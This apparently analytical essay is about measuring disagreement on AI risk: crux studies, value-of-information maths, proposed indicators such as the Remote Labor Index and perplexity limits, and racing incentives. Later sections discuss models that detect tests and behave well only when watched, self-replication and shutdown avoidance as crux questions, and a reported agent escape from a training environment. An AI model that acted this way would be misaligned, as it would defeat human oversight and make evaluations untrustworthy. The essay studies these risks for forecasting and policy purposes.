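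Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the follow-up, which ran in April and May 2023, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, all AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the field. For eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum, made forecasts and met an opponent by video every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

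The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

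Misunderstanding does not explain the result, because by the end each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side did. This counts against the idea that scepticism comes mostly from not knowing the literature, at least among people who have spent 80 hours on it.

The two groups also agreed that AI would become very powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI, close to the concerned group's 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2045, and the sceptics in about 2450. Sceptics who expect the danger centuries from now would therefore learn little about it from what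 happens by 2030.

### What an answer is worth

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the risk if it happened. Those two numbers, with the person's current estimate, determine what the person should think if the event does not happen, because

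current estimate = chance of the event × estimate if it happens + chance of no event × estimate if it does not

In the report's example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and the chance of a crux event at 20%. If the event happens, the participant's risk estimate would fall to 6.2%, and if not, it would rise to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by 0.2 and 0.8, is the original 25%.

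The value of information is the amount that a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a crux. We can calculate it by measuring the person's uncertainty before and after. For an estimate *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Uncertainty is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. At 25%, the participant has 0.81 bits. One answer to the crux, which has a 20% chance, would lower the participant's estimate to 6.2% and the uncertainty to 0.34 bits. The other, which has an 80% chance, would raise the estimate to 29.7% and the uncertainty to 0.88 bits. The expected uncertainty after the answer is 0.2 × 0.34 + 0.8 × 0.88, or about 0.77 bits, so the participant expects to lose 0.04 bits. That is about 5% of the 0.81 bits that knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove.

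The median value of each participant's own best crux question was 5.3% of the value of full knowledge among concerned participants and 9.5% among sceptics.

The measure takes account of how likely an event is, so a shocking but improbable event can have a low value. For instance, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but the median sceptic gave this only a 0.25% chance. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% cannot give more than a 0.6% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 20%, because 0.6% of 20% is already 0.12%. Sceptics must therefore be almost certain that any sign strong enough to raise their estimate to the concerned group's level will not appear.

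### Why a shared forecast cannot close the gap

A question can be informative to both camps and still leave them as far apart as before. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated each question's value of discrimination, the average amount by which its answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. A negative value means the answer should, on average, push them further apart.

There is a limit on what any such question can do. Call the concerned camp's estimate *a* and the sceptics' *b*. If a sign appears, the estimates become *a*₁ and *b*₁, and if it does not, *a*₀ and *b*₀. Suppose that both camps give the sign the same probability, *q*. Then

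*a* = *q a*₁ + (1 − *q*) *a*₀

*b* = *q b*₁ + (1 − *q*) *b*₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

*a* − *b* = *q* (*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (1 − *q*) (*a*₀ − *b*₀)

The left side is the current gap. If *q* is also the correct probability, the right side is the average gap after the camps learn the answer, so the current gap equals that average.

Suppose the camps' estimates are 20% and 2%, and both agree that a sign has a 50% chance of appearing. They will move to 30% and 3% if it appears, and to 10% and 1% if it doesn't. The gap, now 18 points, will therefore grow to 27 or shrink to 9. Those average 18, so the camps can't expect in advance that looking for the sign will bring them closer.

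The equation concerns the signed gap, which turns negative if the camps change places. The average distance between them, ignoring the sign, cannot shrink. The same is true of the report's logarithmic measure of disagreement. If two people give a question the same probability, its value of discrimination cannot be positive.

Now suppose the camps give the sign different probabilities, *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ, and the correct one is *r*. The expected change in the gap is

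(*r* − *q*ₐ)(*a*₁ − *a*₀) − (*r* − *q*ᵦ)(*b*₁ − *b*₀)

Each half of this expression multiplies a camp's error about the sign by the difference the sign makes to that camp. If neither camp is wrong about the sign, both halves are zero. We can therefore expect a sign to narrow the gap only if the camps disagree about how likely it is, which means at least one of them is wrong.

In the ideal case, the camps disagree only about how likely the sign is to appear. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine that Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and at less than 1% if it did not. Their estimates differ only because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they will agree almost completely, whether or not that growth occurs.

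The expected gap between two people can also widen when they disagree about how likely a sign is. Two participants, whom the report calls Riley and Claire, considered whether at least three of five named researchers would halve their own risk estimates by 2030. Riley, who put the risk at 30%, gave this a 20% chance and would fall to 15% if it happened or rise to about 34% if it did not. Claire, who put the risk at one in a billion, gave it a 1% chance and would not move either way. If Claire is right about that chance, the expected gap grows by almost 4 points, because Riley's estimate will probably rise.

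Camps that share a likelihood ratio but start from different estimates of the danger will bet differently on whether the sign will appear, because the more worried camp has more reason to expect it. In the earlier example of an instrument that both camps had tested, the camp at 50% should expect a 50% chance of the sign, and the camp at 10% a 26% chance. After the result is known, their 40-point gap should shrink on average to 33 points by the first camp's probabilities and to 26 by the second's.

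The limit also explains why the predictions in the joint essay by the *AI 2027* and normal-technology camps were poor tests. Writing down what both camps expect is a good way to find common ground, but the predictions they share are the least able to reduce their disagreement.

### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring pairs of opponents together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluation project would conclude that leading AI models could do three things: make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. A version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

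Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a pair they call Blake and Yael, for whom the question had its median value.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that an evaluator finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate if so | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate if not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

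The report averages the two probabilities to about 22%, which gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, a reduction of between 4% and 5%. It instead lists a gap of 21.48 points and a reduction of 5.35%, apparently because it applied a percentage from its logarithmic scale to the gap in points. Either way, the best shared crux would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

Nearly all of the reduction depends on Yael being wrong. If Blake's 15% is the right probability, the gap should narrow by 1.8 points, but if Yael's 31.5% is right, it should not narrow at all. If an evaluator does find the abilities, Blake and Yael will be further apart than before. They move closer mainly when years pass without such a finding and Yael slowly becomes less worried.

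The two camps would also interpret a positive finding differently. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. Some concerned participants thought the finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, but others thought it would be reassuring that evaluators had caught the problem in time. One sceptic, James, objected that a model might only barely have all three abilities, and that the finding would prompt people to improve their safeguards.

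The question can resolve as "no" only at the end of 2030, and it is unclear whether any evaluator's finding has already met the conditions for a "yes". The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would not be enough for a "yes" by itself, because the question requires an evaluator to conclude that models can do all three things it lists. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that one criterion is much harder to meet than the others, because leading models need specialised hardware and meeting it would be work for a team of human engineers. If that is right, evaluators could report alarming abilities for years without settling the question.

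### Different camps, different cruxes

Most questions that mattered to one group had little value to the other. The table shows the value of several of these questions to the median member of each group, as a share of the value of full knowledge.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0 | 2.43% |
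| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0 |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 0 | 0.29% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year | 0 | 0 |

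The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics were more interested in deadly technologies and in AI that had actually seized power or done harm. They distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, and many thought it would be very hard to kill everyone.

The most valuable question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that anything able to convince people they trusted would also convince them, rather than planning simply to follow their peers. The sceptics did not trust alignment researchers in this way, and the median sceptic placed no value on knowing whether those researchers would change their minds.

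As a warning sign, a change of mind among experts is flawed because it doesn't identify the evidence that persuaded them and comes only after they have been persuaded. It may still help predict how a dispute will end. If each camp listens mainly to its own members, a sign that persuades a few respected sceptics could have more effect than one that alarms every alignment researcher.

One of the quick questions was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining problems on David Hilbert's list from 1900, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, so the proof that Claude found in November 2026 appears to qualify, although a panel was to decide. The median sceptic had put the chance of such a solution at 20%, and the median concerned participant had put it at 10%.

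When researchers asked for numbers in 2023, the participants, unlike Yudkowsky, gave this kind of proof almost no weight. If they predicted their own reactions correctly, the proof should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the risk. Their answers are a useful check on later claims, from either side, that such a proof was always going to be decisive.

### How far to trust the numbers

With only 11 people in each group, one unusual participant can change a question's ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing groups of 11 at random from the original participants, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once. A few of the concerned group's top questions kept their places. Among sceptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the other questions in about three-quarters of the samples, but much of the order below it was due to chance.

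The groups also differed in background. Most sceptics were superforecasters, while the concerned group were researchers in AI safety and related fields, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. We therefore cannot tell whether the sceptics' answers reflect scepticism about AI or the habits of superforecasters.

It is also doubtful that people can predict how they will react to an event. Concerned participants mostly expected new policies to change their estimates little, yet three lowered their estimates during the study because of political attention to AI. Some answers changed greatly with more thought. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk after two growing disasters was 37% when it spent about ten minutes on the question. When it spent about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the estimate the group had started with.

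Wording also made a large difference. Participants considered two questions about instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek resources and self-preservation. The question about METR's findings was the best shared crux in the study. The other, whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would show models in different fields behaving this way, was worth nothing to the median member of either group. Participants thought such papers would be easy to produce, or could not tell what would count.

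A vague question can also make people appear to disagree when they don't. If people are asked what they would think if an AI resisted being shut down, a worried person may imagine a system defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a trivial case that only technically meets the criteria. Their answers would differ even if they would react the same way to the same real event. Alex Lawsen pointed out this problem in comments on a draft of the report.

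One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that the main question's focus on extinction was misleading. This reader largely shared the concerned group's estimates of very bad outcomes but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely. The objection has some force, but the two groups still disagreed on a broader question. The median sceptic put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at 1%, while the median concerned participant put it at 32%.

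### Better questions from interviews

The participants may not have found the best questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically in *Conditional Trees*. In interviews, they asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to name plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, then further events that would matter if the first ones happened. They wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers.

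Eight superforecasters then judged a selection of the interview questions, and seven of them also judged popular AI questions from public forecasting sites. Among questions that resolve in 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. If there were no real difference, a result this strong would occur by chance about one time in 40. Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but chance could more easily explain that result.

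The comparison was easy to win because users of forecasting sites pick questions that interest them, such as whether AI will win at chess or make films, and do not try to find signs of extinction. Being nine times better is also a modest achievement, because the seven interview questions for 2030 were worth only about 1.2% of full knowledge on average.

All eight judges were also sceptical about the risk, so the result does not show that the new questions would move both camps. A small group of concerned experts judged some of the questions separately. The question they valued most was whether the world would still lack a highly capable and demonstrably aligned AI system in 2070. They valued the answer at nearly 15% of full knowledge, while the sceptical superforecasters valued it at 0.37%. The experts also found questions about 2050 or later much more informative on average (5.9%) than those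 about 2030 (0.6%).

### Checking the forecasters' record

If nobody can find a decisive crux, people might instead compare how well each camp has predicted recent events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) checked 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, once the answers were known. Overall, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate.

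Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's article *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, language models did much better than participants had expected on several standard tests, including one of competition mathematics, and superforecasters underestimated progress the most. In the tournament, superforecasters had predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

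This is a reason for superforecasters to expect faster progress, but a weaker reason for them to accept the experts' estimates of extinction risk. The experts also underestimated the pace of progress, and a person can predict test scores well without knowing whether a very capable AI would turn against people. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic gave almost no value to questions about what AI could do, so being wrong about them need not change that sceptic's risk estimate much. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a good record up to 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

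### Whether adversarial collaboration is worth the effort

Few scientists have tried adversarial collaboration, but most of those who finished one seem glad they did. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects, mostly in psychology and economics. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project because they had to argue over every choice of method. But serious conflict was rare, and nobody thought the research was worse than their usual work. Twenty-seven would do it again, nine of them only in the right circumstances.

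They were less clear about whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough. The respondents cannot all be right about who won, though many projects found that each theory held under different conditions.

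The survey probably makes the method look better than it is. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Tetlock and Clark had also argued for the method before, and Tetlock co-authored the institute's studies of AI risk.

The scholars in that survey had an advantage over the AI forecasters because they disagreed about subjects such as memory or prejudice, where they could design an experiment together, run it and look at the result. The forecasters in the 2023 study could only exchange arguments and predictions about future events. Most of that study's questions resolve in 2030, so the researchers must wait until then to ask the same people whether they have changed their minds as much as they said they would.

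## Designing AI indicators that opposing camps would read alike

An indicator is a quantity or event that people choose in advance to watch as a possible warning sign. No single indicator is likely to settle the dispute over AI, since even the best shared question in the 2023 study would have left about 95% of the disagreement in place. But the four historical disputes suggest how to choose indicators that do more than give each camp new arguments.

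### A procedure in six steps

1. Choose a quantity on which the camps bet differently. If both give a result the same odds, neither should expect it to bring them closer.
2. Have each camp write down beforehand what each result would mean and which excuses it gives up. Scientists did much of this for the gases they measured on the 1987 flights into the ozone hole.
3. Fix the threshold and the standard of proof. DuPont never defined the "reputable" evidence on which it promised to act.
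4. Use two independent measurers, one trusted by each camp. If they get the same number, neither camp can blame the other side's methods.
5. Check that the instrument works outside its expected range. NASA's software had no standard profile for ozone below 200 units, which is where the real values went.
6. Attach a response that both camps can afford. The cost of respirators probably slowed agreement that Covid-19 was airborne.

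Choosing what to measure is the hardest part of designing an AI indicator, because the camps have similar expectations for the next few years and differ most about what comes later. It is nearly as important to write down in advance the excuses each camp might make for a failed prediction. These excuses are usually auxiliary assumptions, and people can judge them more fairly before they know which side the assumptions will help.

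### Trying it on the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as product animations, architectural plans and data visualisations. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the index is the percentage of projects on which they think a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

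The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% and two other leading models about 21%.

Neither camp made a formal bet on the index. Suppose they had written down the following in October 2025, with invented probabilities:

| | Camp expecting fast change | Camp expecting slow change |
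|---|---|---|
| Chance that the index passes 40% by the end of 2026 | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that, within a year of that, clients spend at least a third less on human freelancers for such work | 60% | 10% |
| Excuse it gives up | "Clients just need time to adapt" | "Freelance work isn't typical of the economy" |

A score above 40% would double the odds of fast change, so an observer who started at even odds would then put its probability at 67%. If clients' spending also fell by a third, the observer would raise that to 92%. If it didn't, the observer would lower it to 47%. Spending is the better indicator because the camps disagree about it more.

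It also suits what the slow-change camp believes. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept a score of 41.3%, or even 90%, without changing their view, but a collapse in freelancers' earnings soon afterwards would be much harder for them to explain. The *AI 2027* scenario depends on AI research inside a few companies, so its camp could dismiss a result that went against it by saying that the animation market was never relevant. Unless it rules out that reply beforehand, the test puts only the slow-change camp's view at risk.

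There is reason to expect a rising score to have sudden effects. Suppose a client tries the AI on a $200 project, spends $40 checking the result, and hires a freelancer if the work isn't good enough. Ignoring the price of the AI, the average cost is $235 at a score of 2.5%, more than the $200 for going straight to the freelancer, and about $157 at 41.3%. The client saves money only once the score passes 20%. But a client who needs $90 worth of time to check an architectural plan still saves nothing at 41.3%. The cost of checking, which the index does not measure, could therefore determine which camp is right about the next year.

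The camps could still dispute the index on other grounds. It excludes projects that require a conversation with the client, which may be the work that people keep. The company that sells the model announced the 41.3% score. If we treat the 240 projects as a sample of freelance work, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the true figure could be below 40%. The camps would have had to decide in advance whether to count the score itself or only the bottom of its range.

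The Center for AI Safety, which built the index with the data company Scale AI, is known for a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Sceptics might therefore prefer Kapoor and Narayanan's group to choose a second set of judges, who would score the same files without knowing which came from an AI.

Designers also need to check that an indicator shows differences at both ends of its scale. Nearly every agent scored close to zero at first, so Mazeika and colleagues also ranked the agents against each other, which revealed progress that the main score did not show. Scores near the top can be just as misleading. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that scores on MMLU, once a standard test of general knowledge, cannot legitimately go much above 93%, because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. A model that reached 93% could be barely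 or vastly better than its predecessor.

If the index passed the agreed level, governments could take a modest step, such as starting to publish freelance earnings by type of work. This would give the worried camp an early view of job losses and the sceptics the data on adoption that they say everyone neglects.

### Indicators of automated AI research

The camps disagree most about what happens when AI does the research that improves AI, and freelance work is not closely related to that question. Toner and colleagues sort the possible indicators into measures of general ability, benchmarks of research skill, and signs from inside companies. The signs from inside companies look the most useful, since both camps expect most benchmarks to saturate anyway, but they are also the hardest to get. Toner and colleagues report that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release,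 and that the early transparency laws do not focus on AI research automation.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group GovAI, proposes more than a dozen metrics for companies to track, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of people, which important decisions they leave to AI, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. The paper argues that no single metric is enough but that combinations can be informative. For instance, it would be a serious concern if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its work.

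Some of these numbers are ambiguous by themselves. A company might employ fewer researchers because AI has replaced them or because money is short, and it might hire more because AI makes each one more productive. Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies report sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Companies are more likely to agree to that, but a figure that only an official sees cannot persuade an expert outside government, and a total could hide the fact that one company has moved far ahead.

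Narayanan has come close to making the written commitment that the procedure requires. In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI was doing. Narayanan replied that even if AI could do every task in most cognitive jobs, no sudden jump would follow, because people would still do the hard-to-define work between tasks. The *AI 2027* camp expects that work to disappear too. The camps could therefore track the pace of progress as task automation approaches 100%, and the hours researchers still spend on the work between tasks.

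The rival camps would have to agree on how to measure the pace of progress. Narayanan thinks that true scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect, and a camp that takes this view can dismiss any measured acceleration. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. But the index depends on the quality of the tests it combines, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

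METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested indicators of this kind in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in pace before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave a median of 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%, which closes most of the gap. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take a day, would change neither group's forecast much, because many respondents already expected such scores by 2027.

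This is the most encouraging result of its kind, though it comes from only 18 people. Taken at face value, the medians imply that the superforecasters would multiply their odds by about 2.5 while the experts would hardly change theirs, so the two groups would reach the same estimate despite giving the sign different likelihood ratios. Even if they agreed that research was getting faster, they would still disagree about catastrophic harm. The survey asked about four extreme events, including world energy use halving or doubling within a year. The median expert put each at over 18% and the median superforecaster at under 0.5%, and even a tenfold acceleration did not close that gap.

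Companies have also set thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, had an unusually definite one. AI self-improvement would become "critical" if, for several months, the company could make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A number like that is a good start, and METR's November estimate that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before would fall well short of it. But OpenAI would judge its own speed against its own past, and its newest proposal for limits names a measure without yet setting a number.

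### Perplexity as a yardstick

The yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. A model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose the model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that came next. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which they call pretraining loss because it describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge body of text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, then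 rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He also published the company's own loss figures. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76.

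Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when people can understand and monitor AI well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in a post a week later. Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not.

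Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the figures, published Anthropic's own and raised three objections. One is that pretraining loss ignores whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers, in which the capability score comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

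| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss is poor evidence that it isn't.

Kaplan also objects that a company could very easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to give models unintended goals. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

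Other critics doubt the measurement itself. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the graph may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text. These problems look fixable. An outside body could test every company's models on the same unpublished text and calculate the loss per character, which would make the choice of tokens matter much less.

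The more basic difficulty is that nobody knows which abilities a given loss implies. Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted where on OpenAI's graph each ability would appear. Without such predictions, rival camps have no agreed estimate of how much more likely a model is to cross 0.7 in a dangerous world than in a safe one, and a warning sign needs that estimate. Perplexity could still serve as a speed limit, which only has to slow development.

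Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's abilities after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention on AI's share of the research and on whether monitoring is improving. These are closer to what the camps disagree about, but harder to measure than perplexity.

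The worried forecasters are less demanding. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn a current model into a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because companies could add to a standard once it existed. They worry most that researchers would keep finding better algorithms without using them, so progress would jump if anyone lifted or broke the limit.

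### Measures get gamed

When a measure becomes a target, people find ways to hit the target without doing what it was meant to encourage. Economists call this Goodhart's law. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a company trains a brilliant model never to use the letter Z. Because the model gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, and it would pass any perplexity limit. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

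An AI company's incentive to game a measure depends on what it gains from the result. It wants its model to look weak under a limit on perplexity but strong on the Remote Labor Index. This is a reason to use both kinds of measure, since a company that hides its model's strength from a regulator still has to advertise it to customers. The best protection for the Remote Labor Index is a supply of new freelance projects that no AI company has seen.

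Proposals to limit the computing power companies spend on improving AI address gaming in more detail. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that reasonable experts would apply alike even when companies relabel their work. They would rather count some harmless research as dangerous than count dangerous research as harmless, which settles the standard of proof in advance. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that simple record-keeping would fail against determined cheating. They argue that stronger audits could hold the error to about 6%, but nobody has yet tried such audits on a company that wanted to cheat.

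### Models that suspect a test

A model might behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could often tell records of tests from records of real use, though less well than people.

Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 80% of the tests it fails to detect and in none of those it detects, while a safe model appears to misbehave in 1% of tests. If the dangerous model never detects a test, a result without misbehavior has a likelihood ratio (dangerous to safe) of about 0.2, which is reassuring. If it detects nine tests in ten, that ratio rises to 0.93, and the result provides almost no reassurance. Observed misbehavior is still evidence of danger, though its ratio falls from 80 to 8.

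So the camps can keep using such tests as alarms after they have stopped being useful as reassurance. This is awkward for sceptics, who would like years of quiet results to count in their favour, and who could fairly complain if the worried camp treated those results as a sign of danger. If 0.93 is the agreed ratio, a quiet result is still very slightly reassuring. The better remedy is to rely less on staged tests. Chan and colleagues' count of subversion incidents comes from models' ordinary work, where a model that behaved well whenever it might be watched would have to behave well nearly all the time.

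### No clear sign in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a psychology experiment from the 1960s. Researchers let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it, but only 10% did so when two actors beside them ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that, besides telling people about a fire, an alarm lets everyone know that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He thinks nothing will do this for AI, because experts will disagree until very late about what each advance means.

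The essay also describes a panel at which Yudkowsky asked well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. This is a good argument for getting predictions in writing, because people who can't say what would surprise them will probably not recognize a warning sign in time.

An agreed indicator is an attempt to build the missing alarm. If both camps have announced what they will conclude at a certain level, then when it is reached, everyone will know that everyone else has a reason to act. But the procedure cannot guarantee that the level will be reached before the danger arrives. Toner and colleagues think AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems were already in use. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate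 Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that there may be warning shots but argues that people must prepare beforehand to make use of them.

Waiting for an indicator is sensible when the response would impose a heavy burden and the sign will probably come early. There is no reason to wait when the response imposes little burden, as with audits and whistleblower protection, which the AI camps already agree on. Someone who thinks that missing the danger would be far worse than a false alarm also need not wait for a sign that convinces everybody.

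### Racing despite a shared reading

Even companies that agreed on the danger might not stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models an AI race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In this model, there can be a "suicide region" where companies deploy early even though they expect to lose by doing so.

In a simplified version, two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If either deploys, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each company 1,000. If a company expects its rival to deploy and holds back, it wins nothing and expects to lose 200. If it deploys too, it wins half the prize unless there is a disaster, so it expects to gain 40 and lose 200, for a total of −160. Deploying is better, though the outcome is terrible. It would remain better at any risk short of certainty, because the rival's decision already exposes both companies to the disaster.

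But suppose the companies could agree to hold back together and earn 30 each from safer products. If they put the risk of disaster at 1%, racing is worth 39.5 to each, so they will refuse. At 20% they will both prefer the agreement, as they will at any risk above about 2%. A shared warning sign could therefore lead both companies to sign, even though it would not change what either does alone.

Companies have also slowed down without an agreement. Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in November. Companies lose much less by pausing for weeks than by giving up a lead, so these pauses are only weak evidence against the model.

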